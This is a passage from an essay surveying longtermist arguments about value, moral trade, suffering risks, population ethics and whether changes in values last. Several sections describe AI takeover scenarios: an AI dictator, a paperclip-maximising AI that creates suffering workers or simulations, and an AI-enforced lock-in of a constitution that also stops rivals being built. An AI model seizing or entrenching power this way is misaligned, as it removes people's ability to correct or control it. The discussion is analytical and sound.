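Real factors would probably be somewhere between the two columns, because a society that thinks carefully about the welfare of digital minds is likely to think carefully about population ethics too. With five factors, making them move together would raise their average product more than fivefold without raising the average of any single factor. Moorhouse has pointed out this effect himself. The effect suggests that good ways of making decisions could be worth more than the right answer to any one question.

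### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

A believer in Dichotomy can accept that good futures are hard to reach and argue that this is why there are two peaks. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else people are likely to make, a civilisation that produces it has an enormously good future, and any other civilisation's future has almost no value by comparison.

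Most of the evidence is about how much experiences vary. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before an epileptic seizure. Neither had to make the trade, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt they would have. In a preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A factor of two is far less than a factor of a thousand, and people may not be able to put reliable numbers on such memories.

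Other evidence suggests less variation. Perceived brightness and heaviness rise much more slowly than physical brightness and weight. This pattern, the Weber–Fechner law, may also apply to some pleasures, but it could apply within one kind of experience and not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

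MacAskill and Assadi suggest comparing ten years that are always as good as the best moments of your life with three days of the best experience physically possible, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. If you prefer the first option, as many people would, you don't think the best possible experience is 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. But you might be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Human brains didn't evolve for happiness, and other minds might be capable of far more happiness.

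All this assumes experience is what matters. If appreciating beauty is valuable in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is ten or ten thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the whole claim, which seems right.

They also argue that although almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that almost all likely ones are. Hardly any arrangements of matter are working cars, yet General Motors makes cars reliably because its engineers are trying to.

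Dichotomy requires a much bigger gap between the best and typical uses of resources than MacAskill's case for improving the future does. If the best use were ten times better than typical ones, most civilisations would achieve about a tenth of what they could. That would leave plenty to improve, but a future worth 10% of the best belongs to neither peak. The two peaks appear only if typical uses are nearly worthless by comparison, so MacAskill and Assadi set their threshold at a factor of a thousand.

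### Futures between the peaks

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than anything else, different groups could divide up the future. Suppose people who want to produce valorium control 30% of the reachable galaxies, and everyone else uses their share for things of little value. The future is then about 30% as valuable as the best possible one. If better moral arguments raised the first group's share to 31% before anyone settled space, that figure would rise by about one percentage point without anyone preventing a catastrophe. The same applies if each person spends part of their wealth on valorium and part on themselves.

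This seems to me the best objection to Dichotomy, since it works even if only a few people ever discover the right values. But it depends on power being divided. If one government or one AI controlled everything and had a single goal, the result could easily be all or nothing.

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that someone who is uncertain about Dichotomy should still give some weight to middling futures. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 60% chance still thinks there is a 40% chance that middling futures are quite likely. If the stakes are the same either way, she should reduce her estimate of the expected benefit of improving those futures by 60%, not to zero.

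She might reply that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true, because the best futures would be much better. But this reasoning favours ever more extreme theories. If a theory deserves extra weight because it makes valorium a thousand times better than other things, a theory that makes it a hundred thousand times better deserves more, and one that makes it ten billion times better deserves more still. The most extreme theories will dominate unless she thinks each new theory is at least a hundred times less likely than the last, and she has no good grounds for such precise confidence.

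### Moral trade

If groups with different values share the future, bargaining may get each of them much more of what they want than their separate shares would. For example, environmentalists might want to protect the Earth, while total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The environmentalists could keep the Earth and the utilitarians could have the distant galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they wanted. Philosophers call this kind of bargain moral trade.

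Advanced AI could make such bargains easier by finding unnoticed trades and making contracts unbreakable. Some groups could also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

Trade works less well when two groups each want as much of everything as they can get. A utilitarian who wants every galaxy for one kind of pleasure has little to offer a utilitarian who wants every galaxy for a different kind. Groups with similar aims can be especially hard to satisfy together. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with environmentalists.

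Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to torture millions of them unless he gives her part of his galaxy. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not looked deeply into the problem, and there is little public research on it, partly because publicity might give people ideas for threats.

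This table summarises whether Forethought thinks trade would lead to a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. The answer depends on which theory of value is correct and on whether people carry out their threats.

| Correct theory of value | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on value; bad things subtracted from good and not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
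| Low ceiling on value; bad things much weightier, or counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling; bad things not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups want the same resources | Doubtful |
| No ceiling; bad things much weightier | Unlikely | Doubtful |

Concentrated power would reduce the chance of a good bargain. OscarD noted that a randomly chosen dictator is as likely to have the right values as a randomly chosen citizen, so concentration doesn't lower the average share of power held by people with good values. But it makes them more likely to hold either all of the power or none. If they could get most of what they want with 10% of the world's power, a reliable 10% is much better than a one-in-ten chance of having all of it. People who seize power may also have worse values than average.

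In an earlier book, MacAskill put the value of the future, if we survive, at under 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to 5–10%, leaving aside the risk of vast suffering, in part because partly enlightened groups might trade with each other. The arguments support a figure above zero and well short of 100%, but I don't think we can use them to distinguish 5% from 30%.

### Aiming for the best future

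The researcher Carl Shulman thinks that pessimism about the future can be a reason to prioritise preventing catastrophe. If dozens of things must go right to reach a near-best future, fixing one of them still leaves the future far short of it. A project might raise that future's value tenfold, but only from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. If wisdom and wealth instead reliably lead people to the best future, a one-in-a-million chance of saving such a world from disaster is worth over a thousand times as much as that project. Shulman would therefore concentrate on preventing disruptions to worlds that would otherwise go well, such as a takeover by a capricious human or AI dictator.

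MacAskill partly agreed. He also thinks we should mostly act as though many people would converge on good values, because our efforts matter more if they would. But he replied that with five factors rather than a hundred, getting one more right could make a large difference, especially in a world that already had the other four. One project might also improve several factors at once. Shulman's point is a good reason to protect the conditions under which people can reflect and bargain. It isn't a reason to focus on extinction in particular, since a human dictator could destroy those conditions without killing everyone.

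Moorhouse has warned against treating a low percentage as a bleak prediction. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the world has ever been, and all the joy and discovery in it would be real.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. In an exchange with Moorhouse, Rafael Ruiz, who leans towards total utilitarianism, instead compared society to a ship that is already crossing better and worse stretches of sea. He thinks we will probably miss the island whatever we do, so he would work on making the ship move reliably towards better water. That would bring improvements along the way, whereas a plan that helps only if we reach the island might achieve nothing.

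Moorhouse replied that nobody has to pursue the best future at any cost. He treats the idea of a best future as a rough guide to which actions have the highest expected value, and hopes that aiming for a great future and improving an ordinary one will usually involve similar work. Preventing a few people from seizing power, for example, helps with both. MacAskill also advises against committing to any particular vision. He hopes for a "viatopia", a society with very little existential risk, room for many moral views and thoughtful major decisions, which is close to what Ruiz means by a better ship.

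Ruiz and MacAskill could still disagree about a permanent constitution that guaranteed common-sense utopia and forbade anything stranger. Ruiz would have a strong reason to accept it, because it would make life wonderful for everyone and be much easier to achieve than the best future. If MacAskill is right that common-sense utopia is worth only a tiny fraction of the best future, he should want to keep better futures possible, even at some risk of ending up with something worse than common-sense utopia.

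## How do views on suffering and on creating lives change the ranking?

People who aim for the best possible future and people who would settle for an ordinary good one both usually assume that a surviving civilisation would contain more good than bad. If it would contain more bad, preventing extinction makes things worse. If creating happy people is not a benefit, the case against extinction rests on the deaths of people alive today.

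### Anthis's case for widening the moral circle

Anthis's 2018 argument for putting moral circle expansion ahead of AI alignment has four main premises:

1. The expected value of the far future is close to zero, so survival alone gains little.
2. The future may contain huge numbers of sentient beings whom the powerful don't care about.
3. A wider moral circle would improve more of the possible futures than alignment would.
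4. Hardly anyone works on widening the circle for the sake of the far future, so one more person could achieve a lot.

Anthis expects the moral circle to keep growing, and thinks powerful beings will probably care about the future equivalents of elephants and chimpanzees. But he puts the chance that the circle never reaches all sentient beings at roughly 5–30%, and worries that the results could be terrible. He offers these judgements as intuitions. The average value of possible futures would be close to zero only if the good and bad ones cancelled almost exactly, which Anthis concedes could be quite unlikely. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that nobody knows whether the average is positive.

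The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argued that people with such doubts should still want civilisation to survive, because later generations can study the question and decide whether to expand. Anthis replied that survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones, so the argument assumes the optimism it is meant to support. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation, but they also find little value in leaving the decision to later generations. They think most of the expected harm lies in futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we could now.

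Anthis bases the second premise on history. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and he expects them to keep doing so for labour, experiments, war games and threats against rivals. Suffering could be useful to them, for instance if punishment motivates workers better than reward. Better technology may end animal farming, which wastes most of what it feeds to the animals, but he doubts it will remove every reason to exploit a mind.

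For the third premise, he lists futures in which alignment research makes little difference. AI might develop slowly enough for developers to fix problems as they arise, or a country with no interest in alignment might build it first. In both cases, how people treat weaker beings would still matter. But a wider moral circle would not help if a programming error produced an AI that cared only about paperclips. He guesses that the moral circle matters in somewhat more cases than alignment does.

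Whether widening the moral circle looks neglected depends on which work is counted. In 2018, Anthis's own Sentience Institute was the only organisation he knew of in effective altruism that was explicitly committed to doing this for the sake of the far future. But Animal Charity Evaluators and its top charities had a combined budget of about $7.5 million in 2016, slightly more than the $6.6 million that went to AI alignment. Anthis argues more convincingly that the work will be neglected in later years, since everyone has a selfish reason to want AI under control, while sentient programs used for asteroid mining couldn't fund a campaign for themselves.

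### Do AI dystopias come from narrow moral circles?

In a comment on Anthis's essay, Gregory Lewis argued that few paths to an AI dystopia depend on a narrow moral circle. Developers who care only about humans might still build an AI that learns better values than their own, while developers who care about every sentient being might be selfish, reason badly about population ethics, or lose control of their AI in an arms race. Lewis said the moral circle would matter as much as alignment only if it took morally faultless developers to create an AI that does no serious wrong, a doctrine he called "AI immaculate conception".

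According to another commenter, the developers would have to be open to persuasion, but not thoughtful enough to discover the arguments themselves or to give the AI a way of working out better values. The commenter preferred to work on giving the AI a good process of reflection, since that would catch other moral mistakes too.

Anthis doubted that reflection reliably leads to concern for small or strange minds, because the outcome may depend on the values people start with. A later comment gave his view some support. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes AI that satisfies human preferences, so animals count only as far as people care about them. If developers followed that plan, the AI's goals would reflect the public's indifference to animals.

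Lewis's second objection was that farmed animal campaigns are a strange way to influence AI. If developers' attitudes are what matter, he said, starting a petting zoo at DeepMind looks better than abolishing factory farms. Anthis expected such direct approaches to cause a backlash. He chose farmed animals because their situation resembles the one he fears, in that most of society ignores vast numbers of sentient beings.

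Other commenters questioned how wide the moral circle needs to be. If a tenth of people care about digital minds, the rest might agree to treat those minds well if they had to give up little to do so, and persuading them to care too would add little. Someone replied that this depends on how much they would have to give up and how strongly the minority feels, and that support for the strangest minds might be nearer 1%. One critic thought a wide circle could even be dangerous, because humans would be outnumbered if an AI gave equal weight to the preferences of every human and every chicken.

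Lewis's first objection seriously weakens the third premise, at least where campaigners hope to reach AI developers through public opinion. It does less to weaken the case for work on the alignment target. Anthis left that work out of his comparison by defining alignment as getting an AI to behave as its designers want.

### Would survival do more good than harm?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried two ways of estimating whether a civilisation that settled space would be good overall. The first was to extrapolate from the lives that exist today. For every person there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 vertebrates of all kinds, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. They judge that human lives are good on average and that factory-farmed lives are probably bad. They are unsure about wild animals, but many small species produce enormous numbers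 of young that die painful deaths soon after birth.

The answer then depends on how much each being counts. Their model gives settling space a positive value if beings count in proportion to their neurons, and a negative value if they count in proportion to the square root of their neurons. Suppose a settled planet has 100,000 small animals for each person, each animal has a millionth as many neurons as a person, and the animals' lives are as bad as the people's are good. By neuron count, the animals together matter a tenth as much as the person, so the planet is good overall. By square root, each animal counts for a thousandth of a person, so together they outweigh the person by 100 to 1. Nobody knows which weighting, if either, is right.

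Their other method starts from what powerful agents will want. Future agents may value what we value, or things we are neutral about, but they are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. People try to make others happy far more often than they try to spread misery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that if future agents can get what they want, the good futures should outweigh the bad ones.

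That conclusion depends on what indifferent agents do. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth +100, run by agents who share our values, a 1% chance of a future worth −100, run by agents who want the opposite, and an 89% chance that the agents care about something else. If those indifferent futures are worth nothing, the average is +9. If they are worth −11, the average falls just below zero. Factory farming shows how indifferent agents could cause such harm, since people wanted cheap meat and were willing to ignore the suffering. Even if indifferent futures are worth nothing, the average falls to zero if the worst futures are ten times as bad as the best are good. Anthis suspects a similar asymmetry, because he thinks a given amount of energy could produce far more suffering than happiness.

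The writer Brian Tomasik is more pessimistic. He has argued that people who settle space could take wild animals, and their suffering, to planets that had none. Anthis reports that Tomasik's comparison of AI futures weakly suggests that an aligned AI would lead to more suffering than an unaligned one. Tomasik also argues that, even without this pessimism, someone with unusual values may achieve more by spreading them, because most people already want to prevent extinction.

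Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless conclude that efforts to prevent extinction are good in expectation on most consequentialist views and at least neutral on the rest, partly because the same efforts prevent smaller disasters and encourage countries to cooperate. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, likewise expects disasters that humanity survives to make the long-term future worse. Someone who doubts that survival is good could therefore still support work against pandemics or nuclear war.

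Five newcomers to the subject later argued against this conclusion as an exercise. One of them, Aaron, wouldn't accept a week of the worst possible torture in exchange for any amount of happiness. If he is right, some suffering is so bad that no number of happy lives can make up for it, and a future spread across galaxies would very likely include such suffering. A common reply is that we all take tiny risks of something horrific for small benefits, such as when we walk to the shops even though someone could kidnap us. Aaron answered that people are bad at reasoning about tiny probabilities, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what is worth risking.

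After arguing against preventing extinction, the five still put the probability that such work does good at between 50% and 95%. Aaron gave a 30% chance that reducing extinction risk would be good if it changed nothing else, but a 75% chance that real projects to reduce it are good, mostly because work on AI alignment also makes vast suffering less likely.

### Farms, wild animals and digital minds

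The evidence about how people treat weaker beings comes mostly from how they treat animals. In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog thinks we lose more expected value to moral errors than to extinction. Nearly every past society committed atrocities that it failed to recognise, and he is suspicious of the idea that they stopped 30 years ago. Factory farming shows that wealth doesn't prevent atrocities.

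He is more worried about wild animals than farmed ones in the long run. Most people would be glad to end factory farming if it were easy, but they like wild nature and want to keep it, even though most wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators. Anthis also expects animal farms to disappear, but he thinks campaigning about farms now is better preparation than campaigning about nature, because he expects people or their machines to cause most future suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are less sure that farms will disappear, because meat consumption per person has been growing for more than 50 years.

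Wild animals also complicate the comparison between kinds of extinction. The five critics repeated a rough estimate that human activity has reduced the number of insects by at least 10% from about 10<sup>18</sup>, or by about 14 million insects per person. If insects have bad lives, a pandemic that killed only humans would increase suffering as insect numbers recovered, whereas an AI that stripped the Earth for materials would end that suffering. Someone who cares mainly about wild animals could therefore judge the two extinctions in opposite ways, even though the human death toll is the same. But the estimate is too uncertain to support either judgment, and people might one day help wild animals or take them to other planets.

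Digital minds could eventually outnumber all animals. A commenter in Tremlett's discussion thread observed that extinction would prevent both their happiness and their suffering, and that people may create most of them to use them. Farm animals are a worrying but imperfect precedent. Evolution may have made pain stronger than pleasure because an animal can lose more offspring by dying early than it can gain from any single success. Engineers needn't copy that, and might find that contented programs work just as well. But they might also fail to notice that a program can suffer, a mistake that is harder to make about farm animals.

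If digital minds matter, failing to create happy ones could be a greater loss than creating some unhappy ones. Bentham's Bulldog points out that most standard theories of population ethics imply that creating well-off people is good, and he doubts that our descendants will care much about creating as many as they can.

### If creating happy people is no benefit

Billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be whether others outlive them. Many longtermists explain why that matters by counting the happy lives that extinction would prevent. This explanation assumes, as Lewis (2018) describes it in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, that creating someone who lives happily for 50 years is as good as giving 50 more happy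 years to someone who already exists.

Michael St Jules, a guest in the Tremlett symposium, rejects that assumption. He wants to "make people happy, not make happy people". Preventing extinction would save the billions who would otherwise die, but he sees no further benefit in ensuring that anyone comes to exist. If civilisation survives, there may be an astronomical number of beings whose lives could go well or badly, so he gives priority to making those lives better.

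Another participant asked whom that would help. Almost anything we do now changes who meets whom and which children are born, so a campaign for better values would mostly cause different people to exist rather than make the same people happier. St Jules agreed that on a strict person-affecting view, where an act is good only if it is good for someone in particular, we can do little for future people. He relies on wider views, on which it is better if a happy person exists instead of a less happy one. He also holds that preventing a miserable life is good even though creating a happy one is not.

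A made-up example shows how much these views differ. Suppose civilisation would go on to contain 100 trillion lives if it survived, 99% of them happy and 1% as miserable as the others are happy. AI could instead kill everyone now and leave no minds behind. Separately, a wider moral circle would prevent half of the miserable lives. The suffering-focused row counts a miserable life as 1,000 times as important as a happy one, and the person-affecting row uses the strict version of that view. The figures are in trillions of happy lives.

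| Moral view | Value of preventing AI extinction | Value of the wider moral circle | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian: add up all happiness and subtract all suffering | +98 | +0.5 | Preventing extinction, unless the circle is about 200 times easier to change |
| Suffering-focused: reducing suffering matters far more than adding happiness | −901 | +500 | Value change |
| Person-affecting: an act is good only if it is good for someone | +0.008, from 8 billion people alive today | 0 | Preventing extinction |
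| Asymmetric: preventing bad lives matters, creating good ones does not | About −1 | +0.5 | Value change |

A total utilitarian would value the wider circle much more if it also persuaded people to create many more happy minds. The asymmetric row could change too. St Jules mentions versions of the asymmetric view on which happy lives can make up for miserable ones without being a reason to create people. On those versions, survival in this example would be roughly neutral apart from the 8 billion people it saved.

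The negative figures don't justify causing extinction. When a voter in Tremlett's thread called the future bad on average, someone asked why they didn't work to make extinction more likely. The reply was that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules against lying and killing. Those rules are especially valuable here because an estimate of the whole future's value could easily have the wrong sign.

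### Can adding a happy life be neutral?

Another participant in the symposium challenged St Jules's view with an argument he credited to the philosopher Teru Thomas. The argument compares four outcomes for four possible people. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
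| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems clearly better than A, because it replaces Bob's miserable life with two good ones. B and C are equally good, since both have three people with the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same three people and the same total welfare of 9, so a utilitarian would call them equally good. So if B is better than A, D is too. But D differs from A only in adding Cat, who has a good life. If adding a happy person never makes an outcome better, D isn't better than A, and so neither is B.

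St Jules replied that which outcome is better may depend on the other options available. People often judge actions this way. Many would accept a poor couple having a child who will grow up with little, but would blame a millionaire who gave his child no more. The critic pointed out that the four outcomes could come about without anyone choosing them, and we could still ask which was better. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single ranking of all possible worlds. St Jules isn't sure he needs one, because he thinks ethics is about doing better by each individual and managing the conflicts between them.

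### The weight of eight billion deaths

Someone who gives no weight to creating future lives may still put preventing AI extinction first, although bednets save lives for less money. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety spending removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the spending saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, compared with about $4,000 each for bednets.

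The result changes quickly with the risk. With a 10% chance of takeover and half of humanity dying on average, averting one takeover in a hundred for the same money would save 4 million lives, at $250 each. AI safety would then be 16 times as cost-effective as bednets even if the far future counted for nothing, assuming the takeover would happen while most people alive today were still living. This is why a strict person-affecting view can favour preventing AI extinction more decisively than longtermism does, since changing values that take effect in a thousand years would not benefit anyone alive now.

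### When worries about suffering favour alignment

In the table, the AI leaves nothing behind, but a real one might. Anthis notes that even an AI devoted to making paperclips could create sentient workers to make them. It might also run simulations full of suffering beings, or fight other AIs that threatened to torture whatever it cared about. For a suffering-focused longtermist, such a takeover could be far worse than extinction, and preventing it would be worthwhile even if human survival had no value in itself. This was Aaron's main reason for thinking that actual work on extinction risk does good.

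Alignment could also make some bad outcomes more likely. One commenter on Anthis's essay imagined a "valley of bad alignment". An AI with no values we recognise might kill us quickly and create little suffering, while one that valued only human survival might imprison us forever. Alignment work that stopped halfway could therefore be worse than none. Even a fully aligned AI could serve a cruel owner, or a public that didn't care about digital minds.

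This gives people worried about s-risks a reason to favor some alignment projects over others. Making an AI less likely to carry out threats, or to create suffering minds as tools, would help even if the rest of the alignment problem went unsolved. Making an AI obey its owner helps only to the extent that the owner has good values.

They also disagree about slowing AI down. A supporter of a global moratorium told St Jules that it would both protect people alive today and reduce s-risks. St Jules worried that a pause would let more groups catch up, so that several rival AIs might emerge and come into conflict. The supporter answered that a proper moratorium would make the paused research as taboo as eugenics, leaving few groups to catch up. Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks it is about equally urgent to avoid horrific futures under AI control and under human control.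 The moratorium's supporter thought AI control deserved much more concern, because a superintelligence could cause suffering on a far larger scale than people could. That is a good reason to fear a hostile AI more than a human tyrant who has no superintelligence, but a tyrant with an obedient one could cause suffering on the same scale.

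## Do changes in values last?

People who want to change values for the sake of the far future need the change to outlast everyone who brings it about. Persuading a whole generation to care about digital minds achieves nothing for the far future if later generations stop caring about them, or would have come to care anyway.

The strongest longtermist reason for putting extinction first is that changes in values may not last. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of our actions fade, sometimes within a few years and especially over centuries and millennia. Human extinction seems to her a clear exception, because saving humanity in the next decade would affect the future indefinitely. In the Tremlett symposium, Mogensen also said that extinction is permanent, while values and institutions can change back. He therefore thought it natural to worry that the effects of efforts to improve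 them would fade unless some event locked the improvement in.

### How influence fades

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) lists four conditions for making a valuable and lasting difference. A campaign for legal rights for digital minds meets them if a world with those rights is better than one without them, campaigners can make the rights more likely, governments that grant the rights keep them, and governments would go on refusing the rights if campaigners did nothing.

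The last condition is easy to overlook. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on Hutchinson's essay, thought that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages lasts forever, a little extra campaigning for it would bring no long-term benefit. Without that campaigning, hens would still have left the cages three to ten years later, so the expected number of caged hens a million years from now would be the same.

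Preventing extinction might not make a lasting difference either, since another species or an alien civilisation might eventually take our place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that saving humanity could be worth about 75% less than it first seems if the replacements would do as well as we would.

Tarsney models this with events that erase the difference an action made. A later war might destroy the civilisation we saved, or, if we had failed to save it, a new one might have arisen in its place. If such events happen at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that a difference remains after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. At a rate of 0.1% a year, that chance is 37% after 1,000 years and about 0.005% after 10,000.

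Meanwhile, there may be more and more to gain. In one of Tarsney's models people stay on Earth, and the value of civilisation levels off. In the other they settle space in every direction, so the resources they control grow roughly with the cube of time. Leaving aside how settlement starts and when the reachable galaxies run out, the total effect of an action is proportional to

∫ *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = 1/*r* on Earth, and ∫ *t*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = 6/*r*<sup>4</sup> in space.

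Making *r* ten times smaller multiplies the effect by 10 on Earth and by 10,000 in space. A modest disagreement about how often later events undo our work can therefore lead to an enormous disagreement about the work's value. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains.

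His main example is preventing existential catastrophe, which he chose because it is easier to quantify. He says the same model could describe efforts to improve values or political institutions.

Tarsney thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. An ordinary person who knew the true odds of every result could write instructions for world leaders and include enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it, but nobody knows those odds. Some institutions may go through a brief period when they could settle into a good or bad form, but we might not recognise that period at the time.

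He also mentions a case in which changing values could have a permanent effect even if the new values don't last. Suppose a society's values get better or worse at random, with no tendency to return to any particular level. If reformers improve them by one step today, every later generation's values will be one step better, on average, than they would have been, even if no generation keeps the exact values the reformers promoted. The effect disappears only if something pulls values back to where they were, or would have improved them anyway.

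### A value change compared with a rescue

Suppose one project would certainly save civilisation from extinction in a crisis, and another would certainly improve its values. The improvement has a 90% chance of fading after 100 years and a 10% chance of lasting as long as civilisation does. After the crisis, civilisation faces the same risk of extinction every year.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Expected years of civilisation gained by the rescue | Expected years of better values |
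|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 186 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,090 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |

When the yearly risk is low, nearly all the expected years of better values come from the 10% chance that they last. The value change is therefore worth about a tenth as much as one that is certain to last. It could still be close in value to the rescue if it improved the future enough. If it doubled the value of every year it lasted, it would be worth about a tenth as much as the rescue. If it turned a future worth 10% of the best into the best, it would be worth about 90% as much.

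To dismiss value change, a sceptic has to think that lasting success is extremely unlikely, not just that most attempts fail. If the better values in the bottom row had a one in a million chance of lasting, instead of one in ten, they would last about 110 years on average, compared with 10 million years for the rescue.

The value of preventing extinction also varies enormously with the yearly risk that remains afterwards. If that risk stays at 1 in 1,000, preventing extinction once gains a thousand years on average, which is very valuable but far less than the billions of years longtermists usually have in mind.

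### The time of perils

The philosopher David Thorstad examines this dependence on later safety in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century of civilisation has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% a century, the future's expected value is only four times the value of one century.

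Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century, so even removing all of it would gain only *v*. The gain doesn't depend on the size of the initial risk. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the people saved are likely to die out soon afterwards, and these two effects cancel exactly.

Longtermists can avoid this result by supposing that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The next table gives Thorstad's figures for the gain, in centuries of civilisation, from removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% a century until the perils end.

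| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain from reducing this century's extinction risk is large only if the dangerous period is short and later centuries are very safe. Otherwise, a civilisation saved this century will probably be destroyed by a later disaster. If risk stays high, the gain remains limited even when later centuries are worth much more. Suppose that value grows with the square of time, so that the hundredth century would be worth 10,000 times as much as the first. At a constant 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk would still gain only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

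Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to manage its technology, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety.

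Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that new technology causes most of the danger and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, people who could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Each country would also prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

He leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every serious risk, because assessing it would take too long.

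### Would whatever saves us also preserve our values?

Ben Millwood, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, used the time of perils to defend work on values. He argued that preventing extinction only delays it unless later risk becomes permanently very low. Most people who expect such a fall in risk point to something like space settlement, which would spread people too widely for one disaster to reach them all. But settlement might also give ideas and social structures the same chance of lasting forever.

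This symmetry is stronger for some routes to safety than for others. To keep civilisation safe for a billion years, a single AI would have to stay in power and keep the goal of protecting civilisation throughout. Anyone who expects this believes that at least one value can last a billion years.

Space settlement protects civilisation's survival better than it protects any particular set of values. Suppose there are 1,000 independent settlements, each with a 10% chance of dying out in any century. There is practically no chance that they all die out in the same century, and the survivors could resettle the empty places. But a set of values lasts only if someone continues to hold it, and every settlement could change its values many times over. Nobody on Earth could quickly correct settlers hundreds of light years away.

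Millwood accepts that someone could reasonably expect survival to last but nothing else to. Hutchinson suspects that she used to put the chance of locking in values too close to zero and the chance of saving humanity for good too close to one, even though humanity might die out a few decades after being saved.

### Institutions that AI enforces

The fact that civilisation has always changed doesn't prove that it always will. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Until now, rulers have died, their successors have wanted different things, and new inventions and foreign enemies have upset rulers' plans. He thinks AI could remove each of these causes of change.

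He takes the most detailed mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say that a feature of the world is locked in once far fewer outcomes remain likely for it in the long run. The feature itself can go on changing, as long as the range of places where it could end up has narrowed. Imagine a world government that wants to keep its constitution forever. It could do so in four steps:

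1. It builds an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts that AI in charge of law enforcement, or builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution. The robots also stop anyone from building rivals that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack destroys them all.
4. It regularly restarts an original copy to check whether the AIs now in charge still have the same goals.

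The last step would be like bringing James Madison back to life to ask him what the American Constitution meant. Human institutions can't do this, so each generation of judges reads the text a little differently. Two countries could also use the method to make a permanent treaty, if each could inspect the other's AIs and confirm that the AIs would enforce it.

The first step is the most doubtful, because the government has to give an AI exactly the goal it intends, and developers can't yet do that reliably. If they fail, they might lock in something nobody wanted. A faithful copy may also be a poor judge of a world its designers never imagined. Madison could say what he had meant by "the press", but not what he would have meant if he had known about minds that can copy themselves a million times. An AI that stuck rigidly to the constitution's text might enforce it absurdly, while one that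 used its judgement might slowly change the text's meaning. The method also doesn't protect a government from a stronger foreign rival.

### Rulers who do not die

Hutchinson notes that dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect, though without the copies.

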